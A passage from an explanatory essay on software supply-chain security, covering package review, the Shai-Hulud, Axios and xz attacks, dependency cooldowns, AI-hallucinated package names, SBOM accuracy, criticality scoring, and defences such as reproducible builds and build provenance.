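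These figures can be combined, very roughly, with Braz's experiments. If a missing check sits in a random line of a typical update, the chance that a second person looked at that line is about 27%. An ordinary reviewer notices that kind of flaw about 21% of the time, so the chance of catching it is about 6%.

Mismatches like the one in xz are common. More than a third of the npm and PyPI updates contained at least one file that was not in the repository, and most of those files were harmless, such as compiled code. A user who treated every mismatch as a warning would spend most of the time investigating harmless files.

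### Sharing the reading

When companies do read packages, they often repeat each other's work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, introduced a tool called cargo-vet in 2022 so that users of Rust packages could share their audits. Mozilla's *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet* describes how Firefox uses it. When a developer adds outside Rust code to the browser, the tool checks whether someone has audited it. If nobody has, Firefox's automatic checks reject the change until someone does, although Mozilla can make exceptions.

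Each project keeps its audits in a file that other projects can import. According to Mozilla's *Importing Audits*, the built-in criteria, such as "safe-to-run", mean the same in every project, and a central list points to the audits of well-known organisations. Imports go only one step, so a project that trusts Google's audits does not automatically trust the audits that Google imported from others.

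The known users are mostly organisations that already take security seriously. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) announced that its ChromeOS and Fuchsia operating system teams had begun publishing their audits. Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2024) records that Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, was already importing audits from Google's projects when a contributor proposed switching to Google's combined set. There is little public evidence of use outside such organisations. The tool also covers only Rust, and LWN's *Vetting the cargo* (2022) noted gaps at its launch, when users still had to work out which audits to trust.

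Sharing audits saves work but reduces the number of independent readers. If ten companies each read a package and each has a 21% chance of seeing a flaw, all ten miss it about 9% of the time. If one company reads it and the other nine import the result, they all miss the flaw 79% of the time. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of cargo-vet, because without it most of the ten would probably have read nothing.

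Importing audits also spreads mistakes. If someone had approved Log4j's JNDI lookup in 2013, every project that imported the audit would have inherited that approval.

### When the update is the attack

After choosing a package, a developer has to decide when to accept new versions, and many put off updating. Wermke and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 GitHub projects by Kula and colleagues, which found that 81.5% kept outdated dependencies. Old versions keep their known flaws, which is why Log4Shell took so long to clear. The usual advice is therefore to update quickly and automatically, but automatic updates will install a malicious release just as quickly.

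In September 2025 an attacker exploited this with a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which the security trade called Shai-Hulud. GitHub, which owns npm, traced it to one maintainer's hijacked account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*. The worm spread in these steps:

1. A developer installs an infected package.
2. The malware searches the developer's machine for secret keys to GitHub, npm and cloud services.
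3. It sends the keys to the attacker and also posts them in a public GitHub repository.
4. Using the developer's npm key, it publishes infected versions of that developer's own packages.
5. Other developers install those, and the cycle starts again.

Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, some of them from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number above 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub removed the infected packages and stopped the spread.

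Reviewing changes in the repository does not protect against someone who holds a maintainer's npm key, because they can publish straight to the registry. An attacker did this again in March 2026 with Axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to communicate with web servers. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* reports that Axios has over 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 npm packages depend on it.

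The attacker first published plain-crypto-js, a copy of the popular package crypto-js. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* describes a version containing a script that runs automatically on installation. The attacker then took over the account of Axios's main developer, changed its email address to lock him out, and published two new versions of Axios that listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency. Anyone who installed them also installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. According to Trend Micro, the malware then deleted itself and left a clean decoy behind.

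The malicious versions were available for about three hours before npm removed them. A project that accepts new versions automatically and rebuilds once a day, at a random time, would have had about a 13% chance of building during those hours. One that rebuilds every hour would certainly have done so, and large companies often rebuild more frequently than that.

### Waiting a few days

These attacks were so short that waiting would have avoided them. In November 2025, William Woodruff, a security engineer, proposed that developers adopt a "cooldown", refusing any version until it has been in the registry for a minimum time. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had windows of less than a week.

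The JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added a minimum age for package versions in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026, as Willison (2026) and Nesbitt record. The compromise of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models, renewed interest in such waiting periods in March. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default unless the update fixes a known security flaw. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions.

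Applying a three-day wait to earlier cases shows what it does and why the exception for security fixes matters.

| Release | What happened | Effect of waiting three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious chalk and debug (npm), September 2025 | npm removed them after about two hours | Avoids the attack |
| Malicious Axios, March 2026 | npm removed it after about three hours | Avoids the attack |
| xz 5.6.0, February 2024 | Freund reported the backdoor after 33 days | Installs the backdoor anyway |
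| OpenSSL's fix for Heartbleed, April 2014 | Attack attempts began within a day | Leaves the server open during the attacks |
| Log4j's fix for Log4Shell, December 2021 | A working attack was already circulating | Leaves the program open during the attacks |

Critics of cooldowns mostly focus on the lower rows. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, replied to Woodruff that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches. Dependabot's exception addresses much of this objection, but it doesn't cover a fix that nobody has yet labelled as a security fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a package's age is weak evidence of its integrity. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells other ways of checking packages, but the xz row supports the claim.

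Like the published lifetimes of flaws, Woodruff's tally includes only cases that somebody noticed. Attackers can also adapt. The Axios attacker published plain-crypto-js about 18 hours before the malicious Axios versions, apparently to get past tools that flag brand-new packages. A three-day wait would still have blocked both, but the attacker could have published plain-crypto-js a month earlier.

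Waiting also works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Otherwise, everyone installs the same malware a few days later. Automated scanners examine new releases without waiting for users to install them, so the danger of everyone waiting is smaller than it seems. But scanners mostly recognise kinds of attack they already have rules for, as Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* says of its own scanner. It adds that waiting doesn't help with ordinary flaws in old versions.

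A short wait before adopting new releases, with an exception for security fixes, seems well worth it. It has few drawbacks and stops the most common fast attacks, though it would not have helped with Heartbleed, Log4Shell or xz.

### When an AI tool picks the package

AI coding tools now make some of these choices, and they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, a mistake that a person with a browser rarely makes. In one of the first large studies of this problem, Spracklen and colleagues put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected over a million package recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). Of these, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages, under 205,474 different names.

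If a language model invents a package name and the installer can't find it, no harm is done. But an attacker can ask the same models the same questions, collect the invented names that come up repeatedly and register them. The next developer who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Checking that the package exists doesn't help once the attacker has registered the name.

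Those models are now old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) ran the same prompts on newer leading models, and its title sums up the result. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that its eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, and that giving them relevant information to consult cut this to 11.5%. These figures need care, because some of the models were tiny by current standards and developers would be unlikely to use them for real work.

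*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether models would correct a user's false package name, rather than how often they make one up. When asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist, 16 of 17 models treated it as real. One of them supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. The model that invented the fewest packages overall still described another nonexistent package, for cleaning untrusted web text, as Microsoft's. A reader who trusts Microsoft would have less reason to look it up.

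AI agents can run code and edit a project themselves, so they have a chance to notice when an installation fails. Two studies of the changes they propose to real projects had mixed results. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of their proposals and usually specified which versions were acceptable. It suggests that agents may avoid new packages because they have trouble installing them.

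*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that 2.5% of the dependencies introduced by agents were versions with a publicly known vulnerability, compared with 1.6% for people. Patched versions already existed in 87% of these cases. The gap is about one dependency in 120, and agents may work on different projects from people, so this is weak evidence that agents choose worse. But it does show that agents often fail to make a check that a program could do for them.

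The two studies give very different figures for how many dependencies agents add (2,128 and 37,574), probably because they count different things. Neither can therefore establish how much agents will enlarge the dependency graph.

Some older defences also work for agents. For example, a minimum package age set in the installer would block a package that an attacker registered yesterday under an invented name, but not one registered last month.

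## Can the whole dependency graph be mapped and its critical points ranked?

Cooldowns and shared audits help a developer decide about one package at a time, but after Log4Shell many companies couldn't tell which of their products contained Log4j. If every product came with an accurate list of its components, somebody could combine the lists into a map, find the packages that the most other packages rely on, and send reviewers there.

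### What the list contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The SBOM for the web page from the first section would list Flask and the six packages that came with it, each with a version and an identifier such as `pkg:pypi/flask@3.1.0`. It would also record that Flask needs Jinja and that Jinja needs MarkupSafe.

The two most common SBOM formats are SPDX, which grew out of work on tracking licences, and CycloneDX. The choice of format has little effect on the contents. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) used the same tools to produce both formats and found that the results differed only in syntax.

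US Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 made software bills of materials (SBOMs) part of federal software purchasing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) then set seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its dependency relationships, the SBOM's author and the time it was written. In 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed adding the licence, a hash (a short fingerprint of the component's contents), the tool that made the list and the stage at which it ran. That revision was still a draft for public comment when *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) discussed it in September 2026. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory in December 2027.

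Current tools don't meet even the 2021 minimum. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 SBOMs that GitHub generated for projects it hosts, across ten programming languages. None named a supplier, which the minimum requires. Prado and colleagues found the same gap in three other generators.

### Where a generator looks

Programs called generators produce most SBOMs, and the contents of each SBOM depend on what its generator can read.

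| The generator reads | For the web page, it finds | It can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manifest, where the author declares direct dependencies | Flask, possibly without a version | The other six packages |
| A lock file, where the installer records the exact version of everything it chose | All seven packages | Python, the operating system and code that somebody pasted in |
| The built software, such as a Docker image | The seven packages, Python and system libraries | Code merged into a larger file that no longer identifies it |
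| The running system | Whatever the program has loaded so far | Anything it loads later |

Lock files are the most convenient source of dependency data, but many projects don't have one. Of the 2,414 repositories that Zhou and colleagues collected, 741 had a lock file in the main folder. Using an installer to create one afterwards worked for 96% of the Rust projects without a lock file but only 19% of the Python ones, mainly because Python projects use many incompatible build tools.

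### Different lists for the same project

Prado and colleagues ran three tools that list a project's dependencies on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, and checked the results against freshly made lock files. cdxgen found about 99% of the packages in both languages. Syft found every Rust package but 44% of the JavaScript ones. Trivy found 84% of the Rust packages and 33% of the JavaScript ones.

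Most of the missing JavaScript packages were development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test a program but which don't run as part of it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development dependencies. In two others, which used different installers, it listed all packages of both kinds. Trivy is meant to leave out development dependencies, but it sometimes listed the packages that came with them.

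Someone who wants to know what an attacker could reach in the finished program can reasonably leave out development dependencies, but they are needed to assess attacks on programmers. In July 2018 an attacker hijacked a maintainer's account and published a version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript, that tried to send local files to a remote server. An SBOM without development dependencies would usually have omitted eslint-scope. Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX specifies which dependencies belong in an SBOM, so two generators can follow the same standard and list different dependencies.

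The generators also use different names for the same package. One project used the publisher hot-loader's modified copy of react-dom, a package from the React web library, under the original name. Two generators listed the copy as react-dom, and the third listed it as the hot-loader package. Someone searching a company's SBOMs for a flaw in the modified copy would have had to know both names.

Bhuiyan and colleagues built the true list of components for 600 projects and measured how many of them each generator found.

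| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The Java column is the worrying one, because Log4j is a Java package that projects usually got through another package. When a project doesn't state a dependency's version, as Java projects often don't, GitHub's generator leaves out everything that dependency brings with it. A company that relied on the generator in December 2021 could easily have concluded that it had no Log4j.

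GitHub's generator usually listed the most components, but in Python projects only about a third of them were on the true list, so longer lists aren't necessarily better. Leaving out version numbers also causes false alarms. Version 77.0.3 of the Python package setuptools has two known flaws, but a search without the version number returns six.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement between generators to their input. When they gave Syft and Trivy lock files for Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, the two generators agreed with each other and with the lock files on all of the more than 270,000 packages. Lock files clearly remove a large source of error, but this result doesn't show that they remove all of it. The study excluded JavaScript because both generators returned empty lists for npm's lock file, and Prado and colleagues, who also used lock files, found that Trivy missed a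 sixth of Rust packages. Neither study explains why their Rust results differ, though they used different versions of Trivy and chose their projects differently.

### An accurate list still produces false alarms

Companies mostly use SBOMs to search for known flaws. A scanner compares each package name and version in the SBOM with a public database and reports the matches. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 such reports by hand, from 16 projects whose SBOMs they had already verified. They found that 104 were false alarms, mostly because the project never ran the faulty part of the package.

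Sixteen projects is a small sample, so the 92% rate could easily differ elsewhere. But a scanner that checks only names and versions can't avoid false alarms. Checking which functions the project called removed about 62% of them. This is hard to automate, though, because public reports of flaws often don't name the faulty function.

An SBOM therefore shows that a package is present, but not how the program uses it. For most flaws, finding that out takes someone who knows both the package and the program. Log4Shell was an easy case because almost every program that uses a logger logs text.

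### How far one package reaches

Registries record which packages depend on which others, so researchers can map a registry without SBOMs. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) maps npm using data up to April 2018, when the registry had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers.

Researchers have counted both the packages that each package needs and the packages that need it, directly or through other packages. A package's users implicitly trust all the packages it needs, and its reach is the number of packages that need it. Flask's users, for example, trust six other packages. One of these is MarkupSafe, which is needed by Jinja, Flask and every website tool built on them.

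Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, any of whom could have published a malicious update. The average number of direct dependencies had grown only from 1.3 in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but each brought its own dependencies, so the total grew much faster. The most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20.

The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 accounts together could reach over half of npm. Some of these accounts probably belong to teams. For example, "types" is most likely shared by several Microsoft employees.

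These figures are old, and two of them are inconsistent. The average number of trusted packages must equal the average reach, because both count the same pairs of packages from opposite ends. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the two should match but report averages of about 80 and 230, possibly because they used different data for each. The concentration is so extreme that an error of this size wouldn't change the conclusion.

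The map suggests which maintainers and packages to vet first. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the average number of maintainers an installation has to trust, and that vetting the code of 300 packages would do the same for packages. But new releases need vetting too, and one release of each of the 400 most popular packages adds up to over 100,000 changed lines.

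Attackers also don't have to choose the most critical point. In 2018 an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream to hand over publishing rights and then shipped malicious code, much as Jia Tan later did with xz. Event-stream reached 5,466 packages, but 1,165 others reached at least as many, so reviewers who covered the top 300 by reach would have missed it. Rankings also depend on which dependencies the map counts. The reach of eslint-scope, another package that was attacked, exceeded 100,000 only after the researchers added development dependencies.

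### The census after Heartbleed

In July 2015 the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative published a census of open-source projects to identify those at risk of failing as OpenSSL had. According to *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026), the census scored 428 projects on a scale from 1 to 13. A project got points for having no website, for past security flaws, for being written in C, for popularity and for handling untrusted data. Having no contributors in the past year added the most, up to five points.

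xz scored 6 and landed on row 254. Its reviewer had written "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious" and noted that only a few people worked on it. But the census counted five contributors in the past year, so xz got none of the five points for abandonment. If nobody had worked on it, it could have scored 11. In practice one tired volunteer did nearly all the work, and a formula that counts contributors can't distinguish that from a healthy small team. When Tan became the second regular contributor, xz would have looked safer still.

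The top of the list holds up better. Libexpat, which reads XML files, came first with 13 points. It received funding and is now actively maintained, which was the census's purpose. OpenSSL was in the top quarter, and rsync, on row 12, turned out in early 2025 to have six flaws, one of them critical. This is encouraging but hard to judge, because popular C programs that read untrusted data nearly always turn out to have flaws. A proper test would compare the number of flaws found in the top and bottom halves after equally thorough searches.

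Libxml2, another XML library, scored 8 and was on row 148. The census had correctly flagged the project, but the money went to others. Last year libxml2's only maintainer stepped down, after announcing that he would no longer handle confidential security reports because the work had become an unpaid part-time job.

The census never scored some other important projects. It started from popular Debian packages, with a few additions, but left out sudo and polkit, which control who can act as an administrator. Both had serious flaws at the time, one dating from 2009 and the other from 2011. Log4j was also missing, unsurprisingly for a list focused on the C code in a Linux system.

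### How the criticality score works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation project, publishes a more general tool that gives a project a criticality score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much other software relies on it. Rob Pike, a co-designer of the Go language, devised the formula:

score = Σ αᵢ × [log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))] ÷ Σ αᵢ

Each signal S, such as the number of contributors, has a weight α and a threshold T. The part in square brackets turns the signal into a number between 0 and 1, which reaches 1 at the threshold and stays there. The logarithm makes early increases count for more. With a threshold of 5,000 contributors, ten contributors give 0.28 and a hundred give 0.54. The formula then takes a weighted average of these numbers.

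The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives a weight of 1 to project age and the number of contributing organisations, and 2 to the number of contributors and the number of dependents. Time since the last update has a weight of −1, so neglected projects lose points.

A 15-year-old library might have one maintainer, no updates for two years and 100,000 dependents, while another project of the same age might have 100 contributors from ten organisations, an update this month and only 1,000 dependents.

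| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Quiet library: value and points | Busy project: value and points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 180: 1.00 | 180: 1.00 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 24: −0.67 | 0: 0.00 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 1: 0.16 | 100: 1.08 |
| Organisations | 1 | 10 | 1: 0.29 | 10: 1.00 |
| Dependents | 2 | 500,000 | 100,000: 1.75 | 1,000: 1.05 |
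| Points divided by total weight (5) | | | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The library scores far lower despite having a hundred times as many dependents. An update this month would have raised its score to 0.64. Without an update, it would score only 0.56 even with 500,000 dependents, the most the formula counts. The table leaves out the other five signals, which cover commits, releases, issues and comments. They all reward activity, so including them would widen the gap.

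The score works as intended at the top of the scale. The tool's documentation, *criticality score*, lists Kubernetes at 0.99, with 3,999 contributors and 454,393 dependents. But Naveen (2023) warns in *Understanding and Applying the OpenSSF Criticality Score in Open Source Projects* that the score mainly measures activity, and that many projects may still depend on an inactive one with a low score. Users can change the weights, though finding neglected libraries would mean reversing most of them. The number of dependents is also a rough estimate. The original tool counted mentions of a project in other projects' commit messages, because C and C++ have no dependency records to count.

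### Projects that leave no data

C libraries are hard to map because they often reach users without passing through a registry. Programmers copy the source into their own project, or a distribution ships the library with the operating system. *the mismeasure of open source* (2026) gives the example of curl, which has roughly 20 billion installations but showed only 10,467 downloads a year on one dashboard. The dashboard's count was accurate, but it covered only the few channels that report downloads.

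Most models record such missing data as a zero, so a project nobody has measured looks unused. They also treat one project's different names as separate projects, which divides its importance between them. The library behind curl, for example, appears as libcurl4 on Debian, pycurl on PyPI and curl-sys in Rust's registry.

The article argues that errors like these roughly cancel out for most modern packages but accumulate for old ones. A C library from before GitHub is likely to lack download counts and declared dependents, to be discussed on a mailing list, and to change rarely because the format it reads is finished. These traits lower its score without making it less important. xz closely fits this description.

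The number of dependents found for xz varies with the source. A registry crawler may find only a few dozen for a compression library in C. But *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depending on xz, directly or transitively. Distributions keep the dependency records that registries lack, so a map that included them would have placed xz among the most critical packages on Linux.

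### What the maps would have shown beforehand

Ranking would probably have helped most with OpenSSL, which lacked money and reviewers. It was popular, written in C and exposed to the whole internet. It would not have earned the census's five points for abandonment, since people were still changing its code, but its score would have been high enough to attract attention.

An accurate SBOM could have saved a great deal of time after the Log4j disclosure. Before then, an affected program's SBOM would have listed Log4j and perhaps Java, both legitimate, and no database recorded this flaw in either. A dependency graph doesn't record what packages pass to each other, and the danger was that Log4j passed text from strangers to JNDI.

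A dependency list made from the OpenSSH developers' own code would not have included xz, but one made from a running Debian server would have, because Debian had changed sshd. Someone who noticed that connection might have asked why a login program needed compression. But the SBOM for a machine with the backdoor would have been accurate. It would have given the right name and version for xz, and a hash would have matched the official release archive, since Tan had published that archive.

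A map that included people might have shown more. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues linked each author in the xz repository to the files they had changed and measured how central Tan became. Tan's influence peaked around the times the attacker took control and inserted the backdoor. Tan also changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin.

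Those signs are much easier to read when the attacker is already known. Any active new co-maintainer becomes more central, and Tan's many translations and documentation changes may account for some of the large edits. Welsh and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for a system they have not yet built. Before anyone relied on it, they would need to run it on thousands of projects with no known attacker and count how many honest volunteers it flagged.

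## What would reviewing the whole involve, and who does any of it?

Reviewing the whole means answering four questions that even an accurate SBOM leaves open:

1. Does the release archive match the public repository? For xz it did not.
2. Does the program that people install match the source code it supposedly came from?
3. Which code runs inside which program? On Debian, a compression library ran inside sshd.
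4. Which code can text from outsiders reach? Through Log4j, it reached JNDI.

In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) split the xz attack into five stages, from winning Collin's trust to running commands on a victim's server, and considered which known defences could have interrupted it. They wrote within weeks of the discovery, ran no tests and say they are speculating. The table covers their main technical proposals and applies the same analysis to Heartbleed and Log4Shell.

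| Defence | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the release archive with the repository | No | No | Probably |
| Rebuild the program from the same source and compare | No | No | No |
| Sign a record of how the release was built | No | No | Only if distributions had refused handmade archives |
| Require a second approver | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| Isolate programs and libraries from each other | Partly | Yes, by blocking outgoing connections | Yes |

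The first three defences do nothing about Heartbleed or Log4Shell because both flaws were in the published source code.

### Matching the release to the repository

GitHub automatically makes an archive of exactly the code in the repository when a developer marks a release. Developers of C programs often upload a second archive that they made on their own computers, with build scripts added. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on. Only 10 used the automatic archive, and for 9 the researchers could not identify where the code came from. The other 42 or so used an uploaded archive or a separate download site.

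Projects could have an automated service make the archive, following instructions in the repository, or distributions could take the code straight from the repository. Either practice would have forced Tan to put the trigger where anyone following the project's changes could see it, though someone would still have had to read it. Some projects have no public repository to compare the archive with. The maintainer of Postfix, a widely used mail server, for example, refuses to share code before releasing it.

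Lins and colleagues also suggest that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of the files themselves. This would have removed the payload's hiding place, but people had made many of xz's test files by hand, so somebody would have had to work out how to generate them.

The xz attack prompted people to search across projects. Przymus and Durieux mention distro-backdoor-scanner, which audits the packages of a whole Linux distribution, and backseat-signed, which checks the path from source code to package. Scanners like distro-backdoor-scanner are probably best at finding tricks that resemble the one in xz.

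### Rebuilding what people install

Most people install programs that someone else has already compiled into instructions for the processor. An attacker who controls the compiling machine can add code that appears in no source file. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, build environment and build instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Strangers can then check for added code by rebuilding the program and comparing the files.

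Most builds fail this test for mundane reasons. Holger Levsen, who has worked on the problem for Debian since 2014, mostly blames timestamps and the names of build folders (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). A program that records its compile time will differ at every rebuild, and a malicious change could go unnoticed among such differences.

The service Levsen describes rebuilds the packages that Debian actually distributes. Debian's own build machines record the environment in which they built each package. The service recreates that environment, builds the package again and compares the result. Levsen gave these figures in May 2026:

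| Debian version | Reproduced, packages for any processor | Reproduced, packages for ordinary PCs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| forky, the next release | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| trixie, the current stable release | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.9% | 82.7% |

Security updates do worst, although people rush most to install them. But there are few of them, and the shortfall for ordinary PCs came from only 15 source packages.

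Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced the same month that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and also blocks an updated package that used to be reproducible and no longer is. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Debian (2026) invited maintainers who can't fix a package to request an exception.

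Users can be stricter than Debian. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, a tool that intercepts each download and installs the package only if independent rebuilders have confirmed it. The package's dependencies must all pass too, so if each package independently had a 97.2% chance of passing, a program with seven packages would pass 82% of the time and one with fifty only 24%. The real odds are better because failures are not spread evenly. In June 2026 a basic Debian image reached 100% reproducibility.

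Reproducible Builds also runs an older test site, which puts forky at 95.4% reproducible on ordinary PCs. That site tests for anything that could make a build vary, while the newer service copies Debian's process, so the two figures aren't comparable. Nix, another package system, reached 93% in 2024.

There were only five or six rebuilding services for Debian when Levsen spoke. He urged his audience to start more, asking whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him.

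Reproducible builds would not have stopped the xz attack because, as Lins and colleagues point out, they don't help if the source archive is already compromised. Rebuilders would have started from the archive Tan had signed, obtained the same backdoored library and confirmed it as correct. A rebuild from the repository would have produced a clean library, as Freund found, but somebody would still have had to explain why the two libraries differed.

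Reproducible builds are a better defense against attacks on the build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the company's network-management software during the build, and about 18,000 customers downloaded the signed update. Outsiders couldn't have rebuilt that software, though, because its source code was private.

### Signing a record of the build

A build record, usually called provenance, describes where a file came from. Enyedi explains two systems for producing and checking such records, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and Sigstore. SLSA specifies the record, which lists the service that built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the fingerprints of every input. Developers traditionally signed releases with a secret key that they kept for years and that a thief could copy. With Sigstore, a developer logs in to an existing account and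 signs with a key that soon expires, and a public log permanently records each signature.

Such a log lets maintainers notice releases they didn't make. It could have alerted the main developer of Axios in March 2026, when an attacker published under his name, but only if he or someone else had been watching during those three hours.

Enyedi argues that these records would also have countered the xz attack. But Tan was an authorised maintainer, so the log would have contained genuine signatures from Tan's account. A build record could have shown that the archive came from Tan's own computer. That would have helped only if distributions refused such archives, and in 2024 this would have meant refusing a large share of the packages that servers depend on.

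Researchers disagree about whether rebuilding software or recording how it was built gives stronger evidence, and Reproducible Builds summarises papers on both sides. Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz argue that matching fingerprints from independent builds protect better against tampering than provenance alone. Their project, DevGuard, builds its software on GitHub and on a platform hosted for the German government, and compares the results. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki argue, in effect, that a rebuild can faithfully reproduce a build that used the wrong tools or inputs. They propose recording which files the build opens.

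Muto and Suzaki's idea seems more promising for xz than rebuilding or signing. Tan's build script had to open two test files to extract the payload, and compiling a program doesn't normally require its test data. A record of opened files would have listed both. Someone would still have had to notice that this was odd, but that is much easier than spotting a payload in a block of meaningless bytes.

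Signed SBOMs have a similar weakness, since a signature proves who issued the list but not that the list matches the software. Yiseul Choi and colleagues had users regenerate the list and compare its fingerprint with one held by a trusted authority. In trials on 100 Docker-style images, this detected tampering that signatures alone did not.

### Requiring a second approver

GitHub lets a project block any change to its main code until a set number of people have approved it. Heartbleed and Log4Shell both got past a reviewer, so this rule would have helped only by adding another. A second ordinary reviewer would have improved the odds of catching Heartbleed's missing check, but probably not to better than even. To catch Log4Shell, the extra reviewer would have had to ask who writes the text in log messages.

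Two of Tan's changes show that approval doesn't guarantee careful review. In November 2021, Tan proposed a change to libarchive, a library for handling archive files, that replaced a function for printing text with a less safe one. The project approved it, and nobody noticed the problem. Lins and colleagues say it is unclear whether this was part of the attack. When Tan later changed how OSS-Fuzz tested xz, an automatic check labelled the change ready to merge because Tan was a listed contact with a history in the project. A person then quickly approved it.

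Even if xz had required two approvers, Collin would have had no obvious reason to reject Tan's test files. The rule also would not have covered the trigger, which was only in the release archive. Tan had created the project's GitHub organisation and could probably have changed its rules.

Requiring two approvers is also hard on small projects. xz had one maintainer in 2021, so the rule would have stopped its development until Collin found a second approver. The accounts that harassed Collin were demanding that he recruit someone, and he recruited Tan.

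### Isolating code, or not loading it

A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes normally can't access. If liblzma had run in a separate process from sshd, with few permissions, it could have returned bad data but could not have changed how sshd checked keys.

Android's developers moved the code that decodes audio and video into restricted processes after a serious flaw called Stagefright. Chromium and Firefox also isolate parts of the browser from each other. Separation slows software down, but Lins and colleagues consider the loss manageable. The greater obstacle is the work involved, because each of these projects designed its separation by hand, and the researchers know of no general tool that would do it for other projects.

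Isolation would have limited the damage from Heartbleed but not prevented all of it. If the server's private key had been in another process, no heartbeat reply could have included it, but users' passwords would still have passed through the process that leaked. For Log4Shell, an operator could have blocked the application's outgoing connections to unknown machines, so JNDI could not have contacted the attacker's server and no code would have arrived.

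The xz attacker seems to have thought about isolation. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files it doesn't need. According to Przymus and Durieux, a change to xz's build files on 26 February 2024 sabotaged xz's use of Landlock. The change was in a settings file for the build tool CMake, whose developers later considered hardening the function that tests whether code compiles.

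Leaving out unnecessary code usually takes less work than reviewing it. systemd's developers have continued to cut dependencies since the disclosure. Przymus and Durieux report that GNU binutils, a set of tools for building programs, is dropping a library for reading data files, and that OpenSSH's developers are looking for ways to make the distributions' patches unnecessary. These projects may not all have been reacting to xz. Each cut leaves fewer combinations to review, although it may also remove a feature or require developers to write a small replacement.

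### Distributions as integrators

Distributions routinely combine packages, so their packagers come closest to reviewing the whole. When someone uploads a new version of a package, Debian runs the tests of other packages that depend on it. A failure keeps the new version out of the next release. In 2026 Debian extended these tests to packages that it rebuilds without changing their source. The volunteer who uploaded the new version is responsible for getting it into the release, which can mean reporting faults in packages that other people maintain.

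These tests detect combinations that stop working. A backdoored sshd still accepted the right users and rejected everyone else, so it could pass them. Packagers also create combinations themselves, including that of sshd and liblzma, which they were better placed than anyone else to notice.

### Watching the contributors

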